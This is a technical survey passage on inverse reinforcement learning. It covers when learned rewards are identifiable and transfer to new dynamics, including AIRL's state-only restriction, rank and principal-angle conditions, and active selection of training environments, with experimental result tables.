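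They tried this on another simulated firm, with a subsidy of 20 percent of the entry cost. The subsidy's true effect is to reduce the share of time the firm is active by 6.4 percentage points, because cheaper re-entry also encourages it to leave. They first assumed that staying out of the market pays nothing, that profits before fixed costs are known, and that fixed and entry costs are not negative. This put the effect between a fall of 12.4 points and no change. They then added the assumptions that profits are higher when demand is high, and that entry costs lie between one period's profit and the average profit from staying forever. This narrowed the range to a fall of between 3.4 and 12.4 points. Together, these assumptions establish that the subsidy reduces the firm's time in the market, and they rule out the usual assumption that the scrap value is zero.

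The method can show which assumption a published conclusion depends on. In 2007, Das, Roberts and Tybout compared three ways for Colombia to subsidise exporters and found that subsidising export revenue brought in the most revenue per peso spent, followed by subsidising fixed costs and then entry costs. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues repeated the comparison with data on 64 makers of knitted fabric. The revenue subsidy returned about 15.1 pesos per peso spent, a figure that needs no extra assumptions because the subsidy adds known amounts to the firms' profits. The other two depend on the restrictions:

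| Restrictions | Fixed-cost subsidy | Entry-cost subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest set | 11.6 to 17.1 | 6.1 to 13.2 |
| With limits on profits and entry costs | 11.7 to 13.3 | 7.9 to 12.9 |
| Also with a scrap value that never varies | 11.9 to 12.6 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The ranges confirm the original order only with the last restriction. Without it, the entry subsidy could return more than the fixed-cost subsidy. Even with it, sampling error remains large. The 90 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry subsidy and from 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy.

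## Rewards that depend only on the state

The ranges for Colombia's exporters narrowed as the researchers assumed more about the firms' rewards. In machine learning, the best-known assumption of this kind is that the reward depends only on the agent's current state, not on its action or the state that follows.

Behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward's shaping term, which contains the average potential of the next state. This average usually differs between actions, and a reward that ignores actions cannot include such differences. The only potentials still possible are therefore those whose average next value is the same whichever action the agent takes. If the agent's actions lead to enough different states, only constant potentials qualify, and these do not change which behaviour is optimal under any dynamics.

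### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues built their method, adversarial IRL or AIRL, around this restriction. AIRL trains a learner's policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a recorded step came from the expert and not from the learner. The discriminator has the form

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

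Here π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the algorithm can compute, and f is a function to be learned. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the learner's policy and record its steps.
2. Adjust f so that D separates the expert's steps from the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's steps a reward of log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

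The reward in step 3 equals f − log π. On average, −log π is the entropy of the learner's choice, so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus. This is the soft-optimal objective with reward f and temperature 1.

Suppose the expert is the soft-optimal courier, who tries the bridge 83.2 percent of the time, and the learner so far tries it half the time. With equal numbers of depot decisions from each, the best classifier's probability that a bridge attempt came from the expert is 0.832/(0.832 + 0.5), or 62 percent. The reward is then 0.51 for the bridge and −1.09 for the road, so the learner shifts towards the bridge. Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier's output D is one half everywhere and both rewards are zero.

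At that point exp f equals the expert's action probability, so f is log π. This is the expert's advantage function, Q − V, which measures how much an action's value exceeds the state's value. It is also the reward that reproduces the clone under any dynamics. With no restriction on f, AIRL therefore learns one of the least useful rewards that fit.

To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into two learned functions:

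$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function g represents the reward, and h absorbs the shaping. If transitions are deterministic, the expert's advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). Under a further condition on the dynamics, g then recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant. After training, the observer keeps g and discards h. If transitions are random, a single next state gives only a noisy estimate of the advantage, and the proof that g recovers the reward does not apply.

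### Two theorems

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. Their first theorem assumes that the true and recovered rewards both depend only on the state, that the recovered reward explains the agent's behaviour in training, and that the training dynamics satisfy a "decomposability condition". The two rewards then differ only by a constant, so the recovered one is disentangled from all dynamics.

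The condition holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the proof, all the possible next states from a given state must have the same potential, and the chains of links extend this to the whole environment.

The two-route example shows why a condition like this is necessary. Its reward can depend on the state alone, with −2 for each state before the goal and 20 for the goal. Both routes pass through the start exactly once, so adding any amount to the reward there changes nothing in training. Once the left route is blocked at its entrance, the added amount changes the forecast, just as moving reward between the left route's two steps did. The condition fails here because no state leads to the start.

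Fu and colleagues note that the condition is met if the agent can stay put in every state and can get from any state to any other. Being able to stay put would also solve the problem at the start, because an agent that could wait there would do so 13.5 percent of the time, and an observer could infer the −2 from that frequency.

The second theorem is a converse: if the true reward depends only on the state, then a reward that is disentangled from all dynamics must also depend only on the state. The claim is false without the assumption about the true reward, which the appendix to the paper makes clear. For example, the courier's true reward penalises the bridge and the road by different amounts, and that reward plus any constant transfers to all dynamics.

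Its proof uses a loop of three states. From the start state, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and the agent then returns to the start. The true reward is 1 for A and −1 for B. A reward of 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b explains the same behaviour. If a and b later swap destinations, an agent with this second reward keeps choosing a, which now leads to B, and receives a true reward of −1 on every loop.

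### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states, four actions and a reward of 1 for any action taken in one state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. The version whose reward could depend on actions recovered a shaped advantage function. Under new random transitions, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the other reward led to a policy only slightly better than acting at random.

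Two simulated control tasks followed. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had learned to pass a wall on the left and now had to pass it on the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" had learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs. GAIL is an adversarial imitation method that learns a policy without extracting a reward.

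| Policy in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Learned by GAIL and transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. With the state-action reward, the point followed its old path, which was now blocked, and scored slightly worse than it did with GAIL's old policy. The theory predicts this result for a reward that reproduces the cloned policy.

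The state-only reward was the only learned reward that made the ant move forward. The ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, but it scored only 41 percent of what the true reward achieved. The same algorithm trained both policies, so the shortfall must come from the learned reward, which was either wrong or harder to learn from. A learned reward that differed from the true one only by a constant would have had the same optimal policy.

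Restricting the reward to the state was not enough on its own. With a state-only reward, an older adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 on the ant, no better overall than without the restriction. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the method learning poorly even in the original tasks.

Restricting the reward to the state can also make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On the ordinary half-cheetah task, in which a two-legged robot runs, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811.2. The state-only reward lowered scores less on the ordinary ant (from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3) and on a swimming robot (from 139.1 to 136.4). This may be partly because locomotion rewards often include a penalty on actions, which a function of the state cannot represent.

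### What the training environment has to reveal

Cao and colleagues objected that the decomposability condition does not state precisely what role the agent's actions play. Their own analysis starts from the fact that a state-only reward cancels when an observer compares two actions in the same state. For a soft-optimal agent, this leaves

$$\lambda\big(\log\pi(a \mid s) - \log\pi(a_0 \mid s)\big) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a_0)\big]\,v(s')$$

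for every state s and action a, where a₀ is any fixed reference action. Only the value function v is unknown. If no v satisfies all these equations, no state-only reward fits the behaviour. If the solutions differ only by a constant, the reward is identified up to a constant.

For random transitions, this is a stricter requirement than linking the states. The two-state environment in which a reward and its negative explain the same behaviour is a counterexample to the first theorem as written. In that environment, the agent's actions make no difference, but state 0 can lead to either state, so the two states are linked. Both rewards depend only on the state, yet they give different forecasts for the new environment. The theorem's proof assumes that all possible next states must have the same potential. The behaviour shows only that the average potential of the next state is the same for each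 action, which is always true when the actions make no difference.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the linking condition is necessary and sufficient when transitions are deterministic, or when each state offers at least as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states. The random 16-state problems may not meet either requirement, but comparing the four actions in each of the 16 states gives 48 equations, which are normally more than enough to determine v up to a constant.

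Linking is also necessary in those cases. Suppose an agent always alternates between day states and night states. Adding 1 to every day reward and subtracting 1/γ from every night reward leaves its behaviour unchanged, because the discounted loss from the following night cancels each day's gain.

### The rank condition

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) list three studies that found AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, but defend the method in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the decomposability condition, which they consider too restrictive and hard to verify, with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the agent's own policy. For n states, they require P − I to have rank n − 1, meaning that all but one of its rows are linearly independent.

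To derive this, they average the shaping equation over the agent's actions:

$$b = (\gamma P - I)\,\Phi$$

Here b is the difference between the recovered reward and the true one. As γ approaches 1, the rank condition ensures that (P − I)Φ = 0 only if Φ is constant. They conclude that the potential, and hence b, must be constant, and describe the condition as necessary and sufficient.

The rank test is neither sufficient nor necessary for identifying a state-only reward. The argument for it sets b to zero without showing that b can't be something else. The two-state environment passes the test, since P − I has rank 1 there, although the reward's sign is unknown. In an example from *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an agent in the middle of three states stays or moves to either end with equal probability, and can never leave an end. This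 environment fails the test, because P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. But if the middle state has a separate action for each destination, the equations of Cao and colleagues force all three values to be equal, which identifies a state-only reward up to a constant. The test fails here because P averages over actions, and the observer's only evidence about values comes from comparing actions.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the rank condition will nearly always hold in large environments. They model an unknown transition matrix by treating each row as random, with all distributions over next states equally likely. They prove that, as the number of states grows, P − I almost certainly has one singular value of zero while the rest are close to 1, so its rank is n − 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. But in such an environment the agent can jump from any state to any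 other in a single step, unlike in a maze. They extend the proof to environments with a few obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers get wider.

Their practical conclusion, that the environment is rarely the reason AIRL fails, could still be right. When actions have varied effects, the equations of Cao and colleagues also usually determine v up to a constant. But the random-matrix argument does not establish this, because it does not take into account how the actions differ.

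### The choice of learning algorithm

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead blame the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only from data gathered with the current policy, while off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), also reuse older data.

There were five transfer tests: one from a maze to its mirror image, two to a more complicated maze, one to an ant with disabled legs, and one to an ant with legs twice the normal length. In all five, a new policy trained with SAC on a reward learned with PPO performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Some of the earlier failures may therefore reflect a poor choice of algorithm for learning the reward or for training the new policy.

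The cause of this failure is less settled than the failure itself. The 2024 paper on transferability attributes it to the high variance of the weights that correct for old data, although the usual form of SAC does not use such weights. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by an overlapping team, reports the same pattern but attributes it to SAC's entropy bonus. If the expert maximises reward alone while the learner also maximises entropy, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the training dynamics. This mismatch between the behavioural model and the agent would not arise if the expert were soft-optimal at the right temperature.

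Either way, two observers with the same demonstrations and the same state-only assumption could make different forecasts because they used different optimisers.

### Later methods

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, keep the state-only restriction but remove the shaping function h. Their method raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the learner does, retrains the learner, and repeats until the visit frequencies match. The learned reward is a fixed function of the state, and they also use it to transfer behaviour across a change in dynamics. Their guarantee relies on the first theorem of Fu and colleagues, so the same caution applies when transitions are random. In their imitation benchmarks, AIRL performed poorly even after extensive tuning, though they had reimplemented it with SAC.

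A separate problem is that the reward learned by the end of adversarial training may mislead a new policy. By then the discriminator has learned to distinguish the expert from a learner that is nearly as good, and it may no longer give low rewards to the bad behaviour a new policy starts with. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) demonstrated the problem with GAIL on the half-cheetah, where the final discriminator gave higher rewards to poor running than to good running. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

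Their own method, DARL, averages the rewards from discriminators saved throughout training. It drops the state-only restriction, which they consider too strict, and instead encodes states and actions with as little information as possible about the next state, so that the discriminator has little basis for a shaping term.

Luo and colleagues tested the rewards under 20 randomly chosen strengths of gravity. As a policy trained on each learned reward, they counted how often that reward and the true one agreed on whether an update had improved it:

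| Task | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

On the half-cheetah, the state-only reward disagreed with the true one about 70 percent of the time. The comparison may understate AIRL's performance, since only DARL averaged over earlier discriminators. No theorem shows that DARL recovers the reward, and its results depend on how strongly it suppresses information about the next state. It learned nothing useful under changed gravity without suppression, and too much suppression removed information needed for the reward.

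Szot and colleagues introduced BC-IRL in 2023. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better, instead of raising rewards around the demonstrations.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) applied IRL to Arctic shipping routes. Agents trained from scratch on a frozen AIRL reward reached goals held out from training in 59.1 percent of episodes, against 8.9 percent for random movement. A reward taken from GAIL's discriminator did as well, at 61.7 percent. Fu and colleagues had argued that such a discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. The test changed the goals and learners more than the dynamics, so it shows that both rewards can train a policy, but not that either is free of shaping.

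*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the environment in a simulated recommendation system by offering progressively less of the genre favoured in each task. Behavioural cloning was competitive before the change but deteriorated as the change grew. Two IRL methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, lost about 17 percentage points of return for every 10-point increase in the percentage of time spent in situations that were rare in training. A method that learned rewards for several tasks together showed no clear decline. The lost return also measures how far the learned policy departs from that of an agent that re-optimises, so better performance here means a better prediction of such an agent's behaviour.

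### When the restriction is wrong

The courier's reward depends on the action, since the bridge costs 1 and the road costs 3. An observer who assumes a state-only reward can still explain the courier's behaviour perfectly. The only difference between the actions is then that the bridge sometimes leaves the courier at the depot, so the equation for the depot becomes

$$1.60 = 0.9 \times 0.2 \times \big(v(\text{depot}) - v(\text{door})\big)$$

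The depot must be worth 8.89 more than the door. Rewards of 8.1 for each visit to the depot and 10 for the door achieve this. On this account, the courier likes being at the depot and tries the bridge hoping to find it up.

If the bridge then opens only 30 percent of the time, this reward predicts that the courier will try it more than 99.99 percent of the time. A courier who re-optimises would try it 47 percent of the time, so even the clone's prediction of 83.2 percent is closer. The data identify the state-only reward up to a constant, so every state-only reward that fits the behaviour gives the same wrong prediction. Identification guarantees a correct prediction only if the true reward also depends only on the state.

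The observer cannot detect a wrong assumption from the data in this case, because one equation in one unknown difference always has a solution. Larger environments often have more equations than unknowns, and a wrong assumption may then leave the equations without a solution. If that happens, Cao and colleagues suggest taking the least-squares solution, which makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. Another approach allows the reward to depend on actions and adds a normalisation, a rule for picking one of the rewards that fit. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward to be transferred in this way. A normalisation is also an assumption about the agent if the observer uses it to forecast behaviour under new dynamics.

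Redefining the state to include the agent's last action lets a reward that depends only on the state include a penalty for that action. But in the 36-square grid with four moves, there are then 144 states, each with an unknown reward, while comparing the moves still gives at most 108 independent equations. At least 36 numbers remain undetermined, as many as when the reward could depend on actions.

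## Observing the agent in several environments

Observing the agent under different dynamics can determine the parts of the reward that a single environment leaves undetermined, without restricting the reward's form. Behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to a shaping term, which depends on that environment's transition probabilities. A reward that fits the agent's behaviour in two environments can therefore differ from the true reward only by a term that is a shaping term in both. If the environments differ in the right way, the only such terms are constants.

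Suppose an observer knows none of the soft-optimal courier's rewards but watches the courier over two periods. In the first, the bridge opens 80 percent of the time and the courier tries it 83.2 percent of the time. In the second, the bridge opens 30 percent of the time and the courier tries it 47.0 percent of the time. D is the value of the door, and V₁ and V₂ are the soft values of the depot in the two periods. In each period, the log probability of taking the road is the road's reward plus 0.9D minus that period's V. Only V changes between periods, so V₁ − V₂ = log(0.530/0.168) = 1.15.

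The log-odds of the bridge over the road, when the bridge opens with probability p, are

$$r(\text{bridge}) - r(\text{road}) + 0.9\,(1-p)\,(V - D)$$

They are 1.60 in the first period and −0.12 in the second. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the rewards and gives D − V₂ = 3.36. Substituting this back gives a reward of 0.1D − 2 for the bridge and 0.1D − 4 for the road. The true rewards correspond to D = 10. Any other D adds the same amount to the reward at every step, including those after arrival, so every reward that fits both periods gives the same forecast for any bridge timetable. The second period rules out the wrong reward that fitted the first equally well, since that reward predicted 15.9 percent for the second.

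If the courier had kept trying the bridge 83.2 percent of the time out of habit, the same calculation would give V = D. The rewards would then be the logarithms of the action probabilities plus a constant. These rewards reproduce the clone and correctly predict the behaviour of a courier who never adapts. A second environment can therefore provide evidence that a single environment cannot about whether the agent re-optimises.

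### Conditions for identification

Cao and colleagues give the general theorem for two soft-optimal agents with the same reward but different dynamics, different discount factors or both. Their condition concerns pairs of functions w and w̃ that satisfy, for every state and action,

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

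Each side is a shaping term with its sign reversed, so a solution is a term that belongs to both sets. If constant functions are the only solutions, either no reward explains both agents or the data identify the reward up to a constant. The 36-square grid with four moves gives 144 equations in 72 unknowns, so constants will usually be the only solutions. Finding that no reward fits would also be useful, because it would show that the agents' rewards differ or that the behavioural model is wrong.

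Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check directly. For n states and k actions, they require

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

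Each P is the matrix of transition probabilities for one action in one environment. The full matrix has 2n columns, and the constant functions always make one of them redundant, so its rank is at most 2n − 1. The condition is necessary and sufficient. It held in all 100 random problems that Rolland and colleagues generated, which had 18 states and five actions. It also held for two 100-square grids that differed only in how often the agent slipped to a neighbouring square.

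Observing the agent under two discount factors can also identify its reward, even if the dynamics stay the same. A firm that discounts future profits at the interest rate might provide such data when the rate changes. Rolland and colleagues show that this method works exactly when the actions' effects vary enough for a single environment to identify a state-only reward. With two discount factors, however, the reward does not have to be state-only.

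If the agent can't influence part of the state, such as the weather, no number of environments will identify the reward up to a constant. For example, an observer can add any bonus for sunny days to the courier's reward without changing the predicted behaviour, because the courier receives the bonus whatever they do. The ambiguity is therefore harmless, at least until the courier can choose to work in a sunnier city.

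Predicting the agent's behaviour in a new environment therefore does not require fully identifying its reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if observing the agent in the third would add no information about the reward. This condition holds when every shaping term that leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in both of the first two environments also leaves it unchanged in the third.

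They tested this on a grid where wind blows the agent about and the wind's direction is part of the state. Once they had observed experts under four wind distributions, observing more experts added no information. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but it gave the optimal policy under new wind distributions. In an economic model of a firm's investment, two environments that differed in the volatility of productivity gave a rank of 552, far short of the 799 needed for identification. But the condition for forecasting behaviour in a third, much more volatile environment still held.

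### Experiments designed by the observer

The observer may also be able to choose the environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities and then see the agent's whole optimal policy. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent is strictly optimal, so behaviour can reveal the reward only up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

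The method first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in each state or move to its partner, which shows which of the two the agent prefers. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. In the second stage, the agent can stay in its current state forever or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter raises α for that state if the agent accepts and lowers it if the agent refuses. The α at which the agent is indifferent determines the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. For 36 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the procedure takes fewer than 20 experiments.

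Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. If an animal always takes the shortest path to location x and sometimes passes y on the way, the observer can't tell whether it values y. If new walls put x at least 11 steps away but leave y within four, and the animal then goes to y, the observer learns that y is rewarding and something about how its reward compares with x's. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes, one location had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. Even the best reward estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 at some location.

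*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Amin, Singh and Nan Jiang, explicitly aims to generalise to new tasks. It contrasts this with earlier work that used several environments only to reproduce behaviour in those same environments.

### Two environments that barely differ

The rank condition either holds or fails, and knowing which is enough if the observer knows the agent's policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the observer knows them only approximately, and a badly wrong reward may fit almost as well as the true one. Cao and colleagues noted that the stability of the recovered reward depends on whether their equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution.

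Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour demonstrated the problem in 2024 by adding a second environment to their two-state example, in which a reward of 1 in state 1 and its negative explain the same behaviour. The agent's temperature is 1. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, it is state 0 with probability 0.25, except that choosing action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β.

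The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is 0.05, the agent has very little influence on where it goes, and the two rewards predict almost the same behaviour. In a third environment, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, while action 1 moves it permanently to state 1. The table gives the probability that a soft-optimal agent chooses action 0 in state 0.

| Environment | True reward | Reversed reward |
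|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second, with β = 0.05 | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Third | 21% | 96% |

An observer would need about 7,500 decisions from state 0 in the second environment for the true frequency of 48.8 percent to be two standard errors from an even split. Halving β would quadruple that number. With only 100 decisions, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the reversed reward could easily fit the sample better.

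Someone who then uses the reversed reward in the third environment loses 4.81 in value under the true reward, out of a best possible 16.2, averaged over the two starting states. (The transition law printed in the paper for the third environment is a milder one, which lets the agent leave state 1 again and gives a loss of about 1.1. The published figure of 4.81 matches the law described here.)

The usual chance of moving to state 0 falls from 75 percent in the first environment to 25 percent in the second, but the observer learns nothing about the reward from this change because it is the same for every state and action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that without β the two environments have the same set of shaping terms. A second environment is informative only if it changes how effects differ across actions and states.

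### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. They treat a reward as a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The shaping terms of an environment form a subspace, which is like a line or plane through the origin but usually has more dimensions. Principal angles generalize the angle between two lines to such subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

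Every set of shaping terms contains the constants, so the first angle is always zero. The second angle is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and the larger it is, the better the two environments separate rewards that differ by more than a constant. In the two-state example, removing the constants leaves one line for each environment. The data from each environment place the recovered reward within some distance of that environment's line through the true reward. If the two lines are nearly parallel, a reward can be close to both and still be far from the true reward, where they cross.

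The distance from the true reward, ignoring constants, can be up to 1/sin(θ/2) times the distance from the lines, where θ is the second angle. With β = 0.05, θ is 1.9 degrees and the factor is 61. With β = 0.75, the largest value possible in the example, θ is 36 degrees and the factor is 3.3.

Their first guarantee uses this factor. Suppose each of two experts would be within ε̂ of optimal if the recovered reward were their true reward. Someone who optimises the recovered reward under any dynamics at all then loses at most

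$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

in value under the true reward. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on the bonus for randomness. They can make the bound extremely loose. For an agent with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards as large as the temperature, the bound for an entropy bonus includes one factor of about 17 million and another of about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the result as a worst-case sufficient condition. It explains why nearly parallel environments are a problem, but it would seldom tell an observer how many demonstrations to collect.

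The second guarantee covers an observer who has only one training environment and wants to predict behaviour under slightly different dynamics. The bound on the loss is proportional to the larger of two terms, one for the error in fitting the expert and one for the squared sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. This angle is small whenever the transition probabilities are close. Exact transfer to every nearby environment would require identifying the reward up to a constant, but an observer who accepts some error can use a reward learned in one environment if the change is small enough.

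To test the effect of the angle, the experimenters trained two experts on a windy grid, one with wind from the north and the other from the east, and varied the wind's strength. They also varied the number of demonstrations per expert from a thousand to a million. Stronger wind increased the second angle. Rewards recovered under stronger wind were closer to the true reward and performed better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with the effects of the actions rearranged.

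### Selecting environments as data arrive

A million demonstrations is far more than most observers can collect. Villin and colleagues therefore ask which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain but the environment is easy to change. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily alter the friction or mass of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In each round, the observer selects an environment from a fixed list, receives a batch of demonstrations from an expert acting there, and updates the reward estimate.

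The method measures how much an environment can reveal about each direction in which the reward could vary. It does this using curvature, the sensitivity of the expert's behaviour to small changes in the reward. The algorithm adds up the curvature from all the demonstrations so far, then looks for the environment that would reveal the most in directions where the total is still low. The curvature depends on the unknown reward, so the algorithm uses its current estimate of the reward instead. It therefore begins with a warm-up phase that cycles through the environments until the estimate is accurate enough to guide the selection.

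For environments on the list, Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the recovered reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. Once the warm-up is over, the rate does not depend on the length of the list. A new environment P adds a second term:

$$\text{loss} \;=\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}\right) + O\!\left(g_\perp(P)\,B^2\right)$$

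In the first term, n is the number of rounds, m is the number of demonstrations per round, d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal together, and d⋆ is a related measure that also reflects noise in the demonstrations. The tilde hides logarithmic factors. More data makes this term smaller.

The second term is a bias that more data from the listed environments cannot reduce. B is a limit on the size of the reward, and g_⊥(P) measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that none of the listed environments reveals. If the courier's bridge opens equally often in every listed environment, observing a hundred times as many deliveries will not change the bias, but adding one suitable environment could remove it. The bias is zero if the listed environments together reveal every direction that affects behaviour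 in the new one. This is the finite-data counterpart of the condition that Rolland and colleagues gave for forecasting in a third environment.

### Rewards and cloned policies in unseen environments

Villin and colleagues compared their method with simpler ways of collecting data and with imitation. Their simulated problems had 20 states, five actions and a separate unknown reward for each combination of state and action. Each list contained 10 environments, and each method received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. They tested the results in 1,000 environments that were not on the list. The training environments were deterministic, while the test environments had random transitions.

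The experiments used several kinds of environment list. In a uniformly diverse list, rewards transfer about equally poorly between all pairs of environments, while in an arbitrarily diverse list some environments are much more isolated than others. Environment design, a method from a 2024 paper by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, selects environments where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. The table gives the largest loss in any of the 1,000 test environments, averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

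| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
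| RIME's single robust policy | 4.91 | 24.47 |

The cloned policy beat the reward learned from one environment on both kinds of list, by margins many times the standard errors. This contradicts the simple claim that a reward transfers better to a new environment than a policy does. Both methods had demonstrations from only one environment, which leave the shaping terms undetermined. The reward-learning algorithm starts from zero and never moves in those directions, so it in effect sets the undetermined part to zero. Another reward that fits the same policy would have reproduced the clone and scored about as well. The learned reward therefore probably did worse because the algorithm chose arbitrarily among the rewards that fit, not because it had less information.

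Data from several environments reversed the result on the uniformly diverse lists, where even going through the environments in turn reduced the loss to about a fifth of the clone's. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, the extra data hardly helped unless the observer also chose the environments well. Going through them in turn gave a loss of 19.59, almost the same as a clone from a single environment, while active selection gave 12.63. RIME's robust policy came close to the multi-environment rewards on the uniformly diverse lists but did worse than the ordinary clone on the arbitrarily diverse ones.

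The simulated experts re-optimise in every environment, so these losses also measure prediction error. The loss divided by the temperature (0.05 here) is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's. In the worst test environment for the uniformly diverse lists, this divergence is about 3.6 for the reward learned from one environment, 3.0 for the clone and 0.6 for active selection.

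The advantage of active selection also depends on the list of environments. When all the environments revealed the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well and imitation remained competitive. On the uniformly diverse lists, the algorithm ended up choosing the environments about equally often. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, it mostly chose environments whose rewards transferred well to the others, along with the most isolated environment.

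The warm-up phase, which the proofs require, made the results slightly worse. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, spending a third of the demonstrations on it raised the worst loss within the list by about 15 percent. An observer who cannot update the selection as data arrive can choose all the environments in advance. The best version of this method scored 12.64 on the arbitrarily diverse lists, nearly the same as active selection, but in a second experiment with mazes it did worse than going through the environments in turn.

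### What an unsolvable maze reveals

The second experiment used lists of 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid. The expert received a reward for waiting at any of three goals. The mazes ranged from almost empty to heavily walled, and in about a third of them, walls cut off all the goals. When the observer actively selected mazes from the start, it inferred as good a reward from 20 demonstrations as it did from 100 when it went through the mazes in turn.

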